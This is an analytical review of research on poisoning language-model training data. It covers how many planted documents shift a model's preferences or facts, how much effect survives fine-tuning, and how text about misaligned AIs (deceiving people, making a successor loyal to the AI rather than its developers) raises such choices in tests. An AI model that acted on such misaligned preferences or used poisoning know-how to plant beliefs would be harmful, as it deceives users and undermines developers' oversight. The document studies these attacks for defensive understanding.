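Some results fit less well. In the 150-million-parameter model, 600,000 tokens produced a shift of 16.0 points, while 520,000 tokens in the 1.3-billion-parameter model produced a shift of 11.2. The larger model's training corpus was almost nine times larger, so dilution may partly explain the smaller shift. The difference could also be chance, since each score averages only 60 test comparisons. If each comparison simply counts as won or lost, the gap is about three comparisons.

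The well-known 250 documents in the gibberish experiments came to 420,000 tokens. By this table, a similar amount of text about Boeing would shift a base model's preference by around 11 points. But the poisoned texts about companies were much shorter. If they averaged 50 tokens, in line with the 37.5 words that Graf and colleagues give for their question-and-answer texts, then 420,000 tokens would be about 8,400 texts, with each of the 40 originals repeated about 210 times. Even the smallest dose in the table would be about 520 texts. Nobody has tested whether 250 long documents would have the same effect as thousands of short ones.

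### Does the count really decide the outcome?

The table suggests that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the corpus, even for famous names. This evidence is only tentative, because the researchers increased the size of the model and the corpus together.

The larger models' size may have offset the dilution, as it did with the benchmark questions that Bordt and colleagues inserted. Training the 65-million-parameter model on 28 billion tokens instead of 2.6 billion, with the same 260,000 tokens of poison, would test this. If the shift stayed near 9.5 points, the case for a constant count would be much stronger.

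The 15 rows are also weaker evidence than you might expect from their number, because the shift levels off as poison increases. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, raising the poison from 5.2 million to 52 million tokens changed the shift by only 0.3 points. When a tenfold difference in poison hardly matters, two models with similar amounts will have similar shifts under almost any theory. The match at 2.6 and 2.8 million tokens is already close to this plateau, which leaves one close match and one poor match below it.

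It's unclear why the effect levels off. The most heavily poisoned models chose the attacker's company in only 71% to 74% of comparisons, even though the largest had trained on each of the 40 texts thousands of times. These figures are averages over three pairs of companies, so one preference might have changed completely while another hardly moved. With so few pairs, it's also hard to know whether the results for carmakers and vaccine manufacturers apply to other subjects.

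The comparisons may also be rare on the web, even though the companies are mentioned often. The clean base models' scores were close to 50%, which could mean either that the web is evenly divided on whether pilots prefer Boeing or that it has almost nothing on the question.

The difference affects how to interpret the close match at 260,000 and 284,000 tokens. Suppose the smaller corpus held 10 clean texts that compare the two companies directly, and the larger one held 110. With more than 5,000 poisoned texts in each, the poisoned share of on-topic texts would be 99.8% in the smaller corpus and 98% in the larger, so we would expect similar shifts even if the effect depended on that share. With 10,000 and 110,000 clean comparisons, the share would fall from 34% to 5%, and a similar shift would be strong evidence for a constant count. Graf and colleagues don't report how many such comparisons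 the clean text held.

The factual pairs used by Zhang and colleagues are a better test of poison that contradicts clean text, since many web pages list Everest as the world's highest mountain. The poisoned models' bias towards the wrong answers suggests that poison can outweigh at least some clean text. But the experiment used only one dose and one corpus size, so it can't show whether more clean text would require more poison.

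### What was left after fine-tuning

After clean fine-tuning, the number of poisoned tokens no longer predicted the shift. About 260,000 poisoned tokens left a shift of 5.5 points in the smallest model and 1.5 points in the 709-million-parameter model. In the largest model, fine-tuning reduced the shift at the lowest poison rate from 11.2 points to 2.3, while a hundred times more poison left a shift of 2.6. These remaining shifts amount to one or two comparisons in 60, so the experiment barely detects an effect in the largest model after fine-tuning.

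At the highest poison rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift after fine-tuning, and the two largest kept less than 15%. The base models were tested on questions in the same format as the poison, but the fine-tuned models were tested on questions in the format of their new chat training. Some of the apparent loss may come from this change of format, so the results don't establish that larger models always lose more of the poison's effect in fine-tuning.

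The format of the poison made little difference before fine-tuning. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the team compared imitation chats, texts marked "Q" and "A", and questions and answers with no labels. All three moved the base models by 17 to 21 points. After fine-tuning, the unlabelled texts still had the largest effect in the smallest model (9.0 points) but none in the largest (−0.3), where the other two formats each had an effect of just over 2 points.

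The 7-billion-parameter model in the 2024 study kept its bias through more post-training than this, including a stage that trained it to prefer better answers over worse ones. Dose probably doesn't explain the difference, since a million tokens per pair is well within the range in the table. Zhang and colleagues wrote their poisoned text in the chat formats of five different assistants, which may have helped the preference carry over to a sixth. They also used different post-training data, and no experiment has isolated the cause. The decline between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in a commercial assistant.

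### Does a changed preference change what the model does?

Users see what the model writes, or the result of a decision based on it, but not these probabilities. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) tested how closely the probabilities are related to what users see.

Researchers continued training eight existing models, with 500 million to 48 billion parameters, on text that included false capitals, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Each false capital appeared in 1,000 statements. A matched set of models trained on the same sentences with the true capitals. The poisoned models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one 96% to 100% of the time.

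The team then tested each model with a guessing game. A simple program had to pick a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the capital was one of four named cities. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often after false training than after truthful training. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the direct preference for the false capital was 99.4% after false training, but the program picked it in 2.8% of games, compared with 1.1% after truthful training.

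A preference score can be near its maximum while the model's answers to related questions hardly change, so an 11-point shift in a test about Boeing may make very little difference to an assistant that helps an airline compare aircraft.

The direct test can also miss damage. In two of the smaller models, with 500 statements per capital, some countries still passed the test because the true capital remained more probable. But those countries accounted for 26 of the 63 games that changed from the true capital to the false one in one model, and 12 of 18 in the other. In Gemma-2-9B, with the full 1,000 statements, accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, while the false capital gained only 10. In the remaining errors, the program chose other cities, because a mix of answers, some fitting the true capital and some the false one, can lead it to a third city.

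The same study tested a real piece of misinformation. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. Police said 183 people had faced legal action, but only 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. Tian and Rizoiu trained a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages based on the posts, mixed into 256,000 tokens, then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

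The model asserted in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Ten of the twelve prompts didn't mention arson, and 13 of the 15 assertions came in response to those prompts. The models often repeated the story of the arrests without the inflated number, so a test with questions only about the number could have missed the false story.

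These amounts can't be carried over to pretraining because the models received the false text last, which favours the attacker. The lesson for the pretraining experiments is that free-text answers can reveal a planted story that a comparison of two fixed sentences would not.

### Vaccine misinformation at one token in 100,000

In the best-known experiment on medical facts, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced part of The Pile, a widely used open training corpus, with false medical articles. According to TechSpot, they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, to which The Pile had more than 14 million references, and used GPT-3.5 to write the misinformation. The models trained on it gave more harmful answers about the targeted topics and about medical subjects the team had not targeted.

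The team then replaced a smaller share of the training data, one million of 100 billion tokens, with vaccine misinformation. This raised the amount of harmful content by 4.8%, according to figures from the paper quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. It took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each, which cost $5 to generate.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes the harm measure as a count of harmful completions to prompts designed to elicit them. This is closer to what patients would see than a comparison of probabilities, but the effect at this dose was modest and the statistical evidence for it is not overwhelming. Carew, a physician who summarised the study, gives a p-value of 0.038, which means that if the poison did nothing, a difference at least this large would occur by chance in about one in 26 experiments.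 The team also used only one training corpus.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on five standard medical benchmarks, but overall scores can hide errors on a single subject. If, hypothetically, 1% of a benchmark's questions involved vaccines, a model that got all of them wrong would lose at most one percentage point. Benchmarks made of exam questions also don't test what a model writes when a user asks for an explanation.

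Tian and Rizoiu found another reason why a general test score is a poor way to detect false training text. They trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on false capitals and tested it on MMLU, an exam with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Its accuracy fell by 4.4 points, but a model trained on the true capitals scored only 0.3 points higher. When they used a false claim about the spleen, accuracy fell by 8 points, and the difference between the models trained on false and true text was 0.2 points. Most of the drop came from the extra training, whether or not the text was true.

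Alber and colleagues also estimated that an attack on a larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles. That is 20 times as many articles for a corpus 20 times larger, so the estimate assumes that the poison rate has to stay the same. If the outcome depends on the number of poisoned articles instead of their share of the corpus, 2,000 might be enough. If larger models partly offset the dilution, the number needed could be anywhere between 2,000 and 40,000. The estimate is a projection, so it isn't evidence for one of these possibilities over the others.

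### How much false text was already there?

The planted articles probably made up far more than 0.001% of the material on vaccines. If The Pile contained about as many references to vaccines as to an average topic on the team's list, it would have about 230,000 of them, and 2,000 articles would be on the order of 1% of that number.

The share could be far larger for a particular false claim. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) searched open training corpora for documents that link vaccines with autism and had GPT-4o classify a sample. They estimated that about 46,000 documents in Dolma, a corpus of 2.3 trillion tokens, supported the claim, or about one per 50 million tokens. The planted articles appeared at the same rate, with 2,000 in 100 billion tokens.

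The attack added about as many false articles on vaccines as The Pile already had documents blaming vaccines for autism, if The Pile resembles Dolma in this respect. In Dolma, 31% of the documents that took a side on the autism claim supported it. Doubling the number of supporting documents would raise that to about 47%. The planted articles covered vaccine misinformation more broadly, so the real change for any one claim was probably smaller.

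Naturally occurring misinformation also offers some evidence that the share of documents supporting a claim matters more than their number. Jia and colleagues asked models about 12 disputed medical claims. Among the three models with open training data, the tendency to repeat a claim followed the share more closely than the number. In Dolma, only about 330 documents supported the claim that magnet therapy relieves arthritis, but they made up 66% of the documents that took a side. About 5,000 documents supported the claim that fluoridated water increases cancer risk, which was 61% of those that took a side. None of the three models denied either claim.

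The vaccine–autism claim had more supporting documents in Dolma than any other claim, but twice as many opposed it. With only 12 claims and no control over the training data, the comparison can't separate the effect of the documents from other differences between the claims. For instance, developers may take more care over a model's answers about vaccines than about magnets.

The wording of the question also mattered. General-purpose models supported a claim in 10% of their answers when the researchers asked whether there was any evidence for it, and in 31% when they asked how the supposed cause worked, as if the claim were true.

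## Does it matter whether the added text is consistent and outnumbers the rest?

Jia and colleagues' 12 medical claims differed in too many ways to show whether the share of documents supporting a claim matters more than the number of such documents. Experiments that control the mix of true and false text give clearer evidence.

### The same amount of false text, with and without true text

*Layer of Truth* used four Qwen2.5 models, with 500 million to 7 billion parameters, and 52 well-established facts. Each fact had a plausible false alternative, such as Marseille for the capital of France or 78 for the atomic number of gold. The researchers wrote both versions in formats such as news reports, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, then continued pretraining the models on these texts alone, with 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of them false.

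The models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time with 10% false examples, 27% to 33% with 50%, and 55% to 64% with 90% or more. Even with no true text at all, the share of false answers stayed well below 100%, because roughly a quarter to a third of answers matched neither version. Among the answers that matched one of the versions, about 11% were false at the lowest ratio and a little over 40% at the 50% ratio. The answers therefore roughly followed the proportions in the text, as in the counting model. The capital of France must have appeared countless times in the models' original training data, but this gave the true answer only a slight advantage.

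Every run was about the same length, so runs with a higher share of false text also had more of it. But the researchers tested copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved during training, so we can compare different shares at the same number of false texts. Each training step used four texts, so we can calculate the number of texts per fact from the number of steps, if the facts had equal coverage. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false answer's, averaged over the 52 facts. A negative score means that the model favoured the false answers on average.

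| Share of false text | Training steps | False texts per fact (calculated) | True texts per fact (calculated) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,161 | 89 | 0 | −4.8 |
| 50% | 5,825 | 224 | 224 | −0.6 |
| 50% | 11,650 | 448 | 448 | −1.5 |
| 10% | 11,310 | 87 | 783 | +3 to +4 |

The first and last rows have almost the same number of false texts. Without true texts, the false answer became about 100 times as probable as the true one for a typical fact. With nine true texts for every false one, the true answer stayed at least 20 times as probable as the false one. This is fairly direct evidence that the number of false texts doesn't determine the outcome when other text contradicts them.

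The comparison is imperfect. The false texts in the last row were ten times further apart, and the learning rate fell during training, so each false text would probably have had less effect even without the true statements. An experiment could settle this by replacing the true statements with unrelated text and keeping everything else the same.

With only false text, the change became visible after about 1,000 steps. The paper puts this at about 100,000 tokens, but each batch held 1,024 tokens, so the figure should be about a million. The changes were abrupt, perhaps partly because a fact counts as flipped as soon as the false answer becomes more probable than the true one, even if the gap had been closing gradually.

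Some facts also changed more easily than others, and many of the same questions were the most or least resistant across model sizes and ratios. According to the paper, concrete and common facts shifted more than specialised ones. That is the opposite of what you would expect if appearing often in the original training data protected a fact, but the researchers didn't count how often each one appeared.

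### What half the text means in a web-sized corpus

The 50% ratio in this experiment is a share of the on-topic text. It is also half of the whole corpus only because the corpus covered nothing except the 52 facts. If 1,000 documents in a corpus of a billion state a fact correctly, adding 1,000 that state it wrongly would give the same on-topic share, but the added documents would make up only 0.0001% of the corpus.

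Reaching the same share takes far more added text when a claim is heavily discussed. Jia and colleagues estimate that it would take about 56,000 more false documents to make the two sides of the vaccine–autism claim equally represented in Dolma.

The ratios in *Layer of Truth* probably don't apply to pretraining, even as shares of the text on a topic. The false text came at the end of training, and each fact came up about once every 13 steps, so there was little time for forgetting. The repetition was also extreme, and some models repeated the same phrase over and over when asked to explain an answer.

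It can also be hard to decide which documents contradict the poison. In another test with the Australian bushfire posts, Tian and Rizoiu kept the correct count of 24 people but left in the misleading wording about arrests for arson. Models trained on this text still produced claims of arson arrests. A researcher who sorted documents by the number they gave would have counted these as accurate.

Later training on true text may also repair less than it seems to. When Tian and Rizoiu trained their poisoned models on the correct capitals, the models gave the right capitals again, but their guessing-game decisions that depended on those capitals did not recover.

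### One false rule against many different errors

Planted text usually repeats the same falsehood, whereas honest mistakes vary. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether this difference matters. For the main experiment, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one corpus, every wrong solution had its own random error. In the other, all the wrong solutions to a given type of problem followed one false rule, such as expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) as *ab* + *c*.

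The main measure is the correct solution's share of the probability:

share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σ *P*(false<sub>*i*</sub>)).

The sum covers every wrong solution that the program generating the errors could have produced, an average of 12 per problem for the random errors. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. These are the results, in percent:

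| Parameters | Share, random errors | Share, one false rule | Share, one false rule, solutions of equal length | Comparisons won, random errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6 | 43.5 | 46.7 | 71.7 |
| 12 million | 31.6 | 45.8 | 48.3 | 84.1 |
| 26 million | 44.1 | 46.4 | 48.1 | 89.2 |
| 86 million | 59.0 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 87.4 |

At 86 million parameters, the model had a modest tendency to assign higher probabilities to correct solutions than to false ones when the errors were random, but no such tendency when the errors followed a single rule. The single-rule scores are slightly below 50% mainly because the false solutions were a little shorter, and shorter texts tend to have higher probabilities.

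The smaller models scored low under random errors partly because small models spread some probability over solutions that never appeared in training, and the test adds up the probabilities of a dozen or so of these. Their low scores therefore don't show that they preferred falsehoods. Even when Krestnikov trained a model of the smallest size without any false rule, it scored only 64% on a similar test, where a perfect model would score 100%.

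The last column shows how often the correct solution was more probable than one particular wrong solution, averaged per token. This is the usual test, but it makes the preference for truth look much stronger than it is when a problem has many possible wrong solutions. Suppose a model gives the correct solution a probability of 50% and can't predict which of 12 errors will appear, so it gives each of them about 4%. The correct solution is then more probable than any one error, although the model gives truth and falsehood equal probability overall. This distortion doesn't arise when a single false rule produces one wrong solution per problem, or in *Layer of Truth*, which pairs each fact with one false answer.

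An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper explained the preference by compression. Correct mathematics follows compact rules, while random errors have to be memorised one by one, so a model short of space should favour the correct answers. Krestnikov has since withdrawn this explanation because two tests failed to support it. In the first, going from one false rule to two, chosen at random for each problem, raised the percentage of comparisons won from 47% to 79%, but the correct share stayed at 48%. In the second, false rules that required the model to store more constants should have been harder to learn, which should have raised the correct share. In the 86-million-parameter models, the share was 55.6% with one constant and 51.3% with 64.

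The rule with one constant is also an exception to the main finding. Although it was a single, consistent false rule, models of every size gave the correct solution more than half of the probability, from 55.6% in the largest to 62.6% in the smallest. Models can therefore favour the truth over a consistent falsehood. The rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the other steps correct, and Krestnikov offers no explanation beyond that.

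The main contrast also held in larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. The correct share was 54% to 57% with random errors and 49% to 51% with one false rule. Krestnikov also tried English Wikipedia paragraphs, replacing names the same way throughout the corpus, so France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo. When half the text was altered, models gave the original paragraph a higher probability in 46% to 49% of comparisons, so they again did not favor the true version.

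### How much does consistency help an attacker?

This evidence suggests that consistency removes a disadvantage but doesn't let a few documents outweigh many. When errors were as common as correct solutions, random errors lost about nine percentage points of probability, while errors that followed one rule neither gained nor lost much. An attacker with a consistent message would therefore still need about as many documents as contradict it.

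Frequency had a large effect once one side outnumbered the other. In the smallest models, a single false rule won 72% of comparisons when it accounted for 60% of the solutions, and 90% when it accounted for 80%. Random errors had much less effect, even with an 80% majority. When Krestnikov gave 86-million-parameter models four different random errors for every correct solution, the correct one still received 36% of the probability and won 76% of its comparisons with a wrong one. The gap between the two results is large enough to matter, though its exact size means little because the experiments used different model sizes and corpora.

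If 200 web pages give the right date for an event and 800 give wrong ones, spread evenly over 40 different dates, the right date is still ten times as common as any other. If an attacker then adds 250 pages that all give the same wrong date, that date becomes the most common answer, even though the attacker added far fewer pages than the 800 that were already wrong.

This also affects what users see, because a model often writes its most probable answer. When Krestnikov had the 86-million-parameter models solve problems themselves, those trained with random errors got 52.8% right and those trained with one false rule got 35.5%, even though the training data contained the same number of wrong solutions.

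Clean text can also be inconsistent. People who write correctly about the height of Everest give about the same figure, but people who write about Boeing and Airbus presumably express different preferences for different reasons. Clean text may therefore counteract a consistent message less on matters of opinion than on matters of fact. But some natural misinformation, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, is also highly consistent because people copy it from one another. An attacker's documents would be hard to distinguish from such misinformation by their content.

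### Style and source

When two documents contradict each other, one may influence a model more than the other. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, invented 1,000 people and gave each two conflicting sets of details, such as birth date, university and employer. For each person, they wrote five texts presenting one set in one style and five presenting the other set in a different style. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, on all of the texts, then checked which version of each detail the model assigned a higher probability.

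The model favoured details from newspaper-style texts over those from novel-style texts 64% of the time, and over those from social media posts 61% of the time. It favoured correctly spelled texts over badly spelled ones 60% of the time, and newspaper and scientific styles about equally. It still preferred newspapers to novels when the test sentences were written in the style of a novel, so it wasn't just matching styles. Among Pythia models, the preference for newspaper style over social media grew with model size.

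Li and colleagues suspected that models learn which kinds of text tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they attributed texts to two groups of invented newspapers that gave conflicting accounts of the same people. For some people, most of the other texts agreed with the first group. For the rest, each group had one text and no other text supported either version. After fine-tuning, the model favoured the first group's version for these people too, and the preference was stronger when a larger majority had agreed with that group about the other people.

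The same method could undo the preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when other texts agreed equally often with the newspaper and novel versions, and it reversed when they agreed with the novel versions nine times out of ten.

If this also happens in pretraining, a poisoned document's influence depends partly on whether similar documents are usually accurate, so neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the text on a subject fully describes an attack. A site that contradicted well-known facts on many subjects might lose influence on all of them. But the experiments used fine-tuning and imaginary people unknown to the model. The preferences were also only around 60% when the numbers were equal, which is modest compared with the effect of a large majority. A newspaper style alone is therefore unlikely to make up for being outnumbered a hundred to one.

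### When the web gives two answers

A model can learn both a true claim and a false one, so the false claim can matter without replacing the true one. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 1,094 questions on which published sources disagree, such as whether Mother Teresa was born on 26 or 27 August 1910. They told the models to answer from memory and to mention every answer they recalled if sources differed. The best model, Kimi K3, gave both answers to 52% of the questions and only one to 45%.

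The researchers then counted how many documents in a public web corpus supported each answer. For each question, they related the proportion of models that gave both answers, one or neither to the two counts:

outcome = *α* + *β*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>majority</sub> + *β*<sub>2</sub>*z*<sub>minority</sub>.

Each *z* is the logarithm of a document count, measured in standard deviations from its average. The table gives the change in percentage points that goes with an increase of one standard deviation in one count while the other stays the same:

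| More documents supporting | Both answers | Only one answer | Neither answer, or an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The more common answer | −4.0 | +14.2 | −10.2 |
| The less common answer | +15.1 | −15.4 | +0.3 |

Models were more likely to have learned at least one answer when more text supported the majority answer, and to have learned both when more text supported the minority answer. A model may therefore learn an account even if most of the text doesn't support it, although this is a much weaker effect than making the model assert that account as the only answer.

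These are associations, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating them as causes. Most developers don't disclose their training data, so the counts come from a corpus that may differ from what the models were trained on. When many documents support the minority answer, the disagreement may also be well known. Models that gave both of Mother Teresa's dates typically explained that the second was the date of her baptism, and they could have learned that from a single web page.

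The questions also concern mostly obscure details, and both answers had support from reputable sources, which a planted falsehood would normally lack. Better evidence is hard to find because, as *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out, very few studies have examined conflicts between facts in a model's own memory. One of them, *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024), found that text in the prompt changed models' answers less on disputed or changing facts than on stable ones, which suggests that disagreement in the training data doesn't simply make a model easier to sway. It is unknown whether further training on one side of a dispute would meet the same resistance.

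## How much text does it take to change behaviour on a broad theme?

Unlike a birth date or a capital city, which has one right answer, a broad theme such as how AI systems behave or how well a government performs covers thousands of questions. A model may answer many of them from general associations.

### Text about how AI systems behave

Much of the web's writing about AI, from science fiction to safety research, describes machines that deceive people or resist being shut down. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on such text makes a model act the same way when it answers as an AI assistant. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a shorter stage that adds longer and better documents.

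The baseline model was trained on the natural mix of text, and another model on a corpus filtered to remove most writing about AI. The remaining models were trained on the natural mix plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave either badly ("misaligned") or well ("aligned"). In the main runs, the synthetic documents made up about 1% of the text, or 5 billion tokens in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining.

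The test had 4,174 questions, each with a misaligned and an aligned option. In one, the AI is designing its successor and must choose whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the team generated about 2,800 documents of each kind describing similar situations, averaging about 740 tokens. The other 1,503 questions had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect generalised.

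These are the percentages of misaligned choices, before and after identical post-training:

| Training text | Matched questions, base model | Other questions, base model | Matched questions, after post-training | Other questions, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| AI text filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Misaligned text throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
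| Misaligned text in midtraining only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 44.6 | 37.9 |
| Misaligned text at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |
| Aligned text throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Aligned text in midtraining only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 | 21.6 |
| Aligned text at the very end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |

In the main runs, 5.5 billion tokens about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51% on the matched questions and had no effect on the others. The same amount of text about aligned AIs lowered the rate to 9% on the matched questions and 6% on the others. Filtering lowered it to 31% and 22%, respectively.

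The team could afford only one training run per model. Chance differences between runs might explain a rise of 6 points, but they are unlikely to explain a fall of 36. The test is also simple, since the model only picks a letter, and midtraining included a billion tokens of multiple-choice practice. The test doesn't show how an agent would behave with real tools.

### How large a share was the added text?

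The filter flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, or about 46.5 billion tokens. If all of that was about AI, the 5 billion added tokens made up about a tenth of the text on the subject.

But the filter certainly flagged too many documents. Its designers wanted it to catch all 230 sample documents that showed AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and they accepted many false alarms. It removed any document that contained certain terms, such as "transformer", or both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". Many of the flagged documents were about software, biology or military matters, and one was a podcast transcript about a hypothetical rival human species.

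Nobody has counted how much of the flagged text describes how AI systems behave. The table shows what the shares would be under different assumptions, with 250 documents of 1,680 tokens (the amount in the well-known gibberish experiment) for comparison:

| Part of the flagged text that is really on-topic | Clean on-topic tokens | Share held by 5 billion added tokens | Share held by 250 documents |
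|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 46.5 billion | 10% | 0.0009% |
| A tenth | 4.65 billion | 52% | 0.009% |
| A hundredth | 465 million | 91% | 0.09% |

Whichever row is closest, the added text was about 12,000 times the amount in 250 documents. No run used only hundreds of documents, and Tice and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether a small fixed quantity would be enough.

The team has some evidence that it used more text than it needed. The models usually reached their final rates of misaligned choices early in midtraining. The team tested them every 8.4 billion tokens, so by the first test in that stage a model had trained on roughly 84 million synthetic midtraining tokens, or about 110,000 documents. That is much less than 5.5 billion tokens, but still hundreds of times more than 250 documents.

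Being on-topic wasn't enough to make text effective, either. The team also tried adding stories with kind and reliable AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to give the hero an AI companion. The 881 million tokens of stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the 500 million tokens of scenario documents in midtraining. Many of the stories' tokens were plot and scenery, and the AI was rarely in the kind of high-stakes situation that the test covered.

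### Why did equal amounts have unequal effects?

The counting model can't explain both main results. Suppose the baseline's 45% reflects the balance of the relevant text, and the added documents make up a share *s* of that text after the addition. The predicted rates of misaligned choices are

- 0.45 × (1 − *s*) + *s* with misaligned documents
- 0.45 × (1 − *s*) with aligned documents.

If *s* is 10%, as the filter's count implies, the predictions are about 50% and 40%. The first is almost exactly right, but the second is far above the observed 9%. Predicting 9% requires an *s* of about 80%, but then the misaligned documents should have raised the rate to 89%.

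One possible reason is that the web already has plenty of stories about dangerous machines, so the model learns little from more of them, while descriptions of an AI resisting temptation are scarce. When Tice and colleagues labelled a sample of documents to check their filter, they found that naturally occurring positive text was rare. Another possible reason is that the aligned documents often describe the misaligned option and explain why the AI rejected it, so the model may learn more from them about the choice it has to make. These explanations are plausible, but the team didn't test them separately.

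The timing of the documents also matters. When the team added 500 million synthetic tokens at the end of training, the effects were much less lopsided: misaligned text raised the rate by 29 points and aligned text lowered it by 44. Percentage points understate the difference somewhat, because a rate can't fall below zero. Misaligned text multiplied the odds of a misaligned choice by about 3.4, while aligned text divided them by about 89.

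This late text had the largest effect on the base models, although there was only about a tenth as much of it. Half of the final billion tokens were synthetic, and no clean pretraining text followed them. If the other half contained the usual share of text about AI, as measured by the filter, the synthetic documents made up about 93% of the on-topic text at that point.

The result for the model with misaligned text throughout is harder to explain. It trained on the same kind and amount of misaligned text in midtraining as the midtraining-only model, and ten times as much before that, yet it made fewer misaligned choices (51% compared with 67%). Its rate fell substantially during the first part of midtraining, while it was still training on misaligned documents, and the team found no obvious mistake in the set-up that would explain this.

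### What survives later training

Post-training used 2.15 million example conversations, which the models went through twice, and over 250,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, the model with aligned text throughout still made misaligned choices only 13% of the time on matched questions, compared with 35% for the baseline. Misaligned text from the last stages still raised the rate by about 10 points. But the model with misaligned text throughout had a rate of 27%, lower than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target, though part of the fall in that model's rate had already happened in midtraining.

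These effects lasted partly because the post-training data didn't contradict them. Its safety examples mostly covered refusing dangerous or toxic requests, whereas the test covered deception and power-seeking. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) shows what can happen when later examples do contradict the planted text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about a fictional charter for assigning trading ships. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 decisions in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

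When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples were replaced with ones that favoured profit over the charter. The model could still recite the charter, and its answers still expressed a preference for following rules, so ordinary conversation wouldn't have revealed the change. Across three models and up to a billion tokens of documents, the mix of fine-tuning examples mattered more than the amount of earlier text.

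The charter was invented, so there was no clean web text about it to counteract the documents. Changing behaviour on a real theme would presumably take at least as much text, and a small amount of later training by the developer could undo the change if it happened to address the same choices.

### Thousands of documents instead of millions

In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used much less text. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 3,000 synthetic documents that linked helpful, honest AI assistants with concern for animals. The documents, such as institutional reports, presented animal welfare as part of competent decision-making without telling the reader to care about it. The model scored 77% on a 26-question test about situations such as farming, research and wildlife management, while a version trained on question-and-answer pairs with similar content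 scored 40%.

A few thousand documents could noticeably change answers across a fairly broad theme, including in situations that no document described. The comparison doesn't show that documents work better than question-and-answer pairs, because the document-trained model was trained on about 5.1 million tokens on the subject and the question-and-answer model on only 190,000.

However, the experiment's conditions made the documents more likely to have an effect. The documents came after all the original pretraining, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh chose animal welfare partly because existing training data contain little about it. The advantage also disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples. Those examples didn't argue against compassion for animals, so this may be the same forgetting that affects other inserted text. It is unknown whether 3,000 documents scattered through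 trillions of tokens would have any effect.

### State media in the training data

Some evidence on politics comes from text that was already on the web, in quantities no ordinary attacker could match. For *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 530,000 Chinese newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 199,000 articles from an app that promotes official ideology. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus, for documents whose wording overlapped heavily with these articles.

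About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, matched the state's wording. That is 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24% depending on the keyword. Among documents about football or the weather, it was close to 1.64%. The overall share therefore understates how much of the text on Chinese politics repeats the state's wording.

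Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would have removed only a small part of the material. Commercial models had apparently trained on it too. When the researchers gave five of them the first half of a distinctive state-media phrase, the models completed it nearly word for word 3% to 10% of the time.

To test how the text affects a model, the team continued pretraining separate copies of Llama 2 13B on scripted news, other state-controlled news and ordinary Chinese web pages. They then fine-tuned each copy on the same English instructions and asked it, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. The copy trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model did almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

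The model was first tested at 6,400 articles, so fewer might have been enough. The other two sets of documents also made answers more favourable, though less so, so some of the shift came from training on Chinese text in general. The 80% win rate measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much, but some changes were large. The original model answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy.

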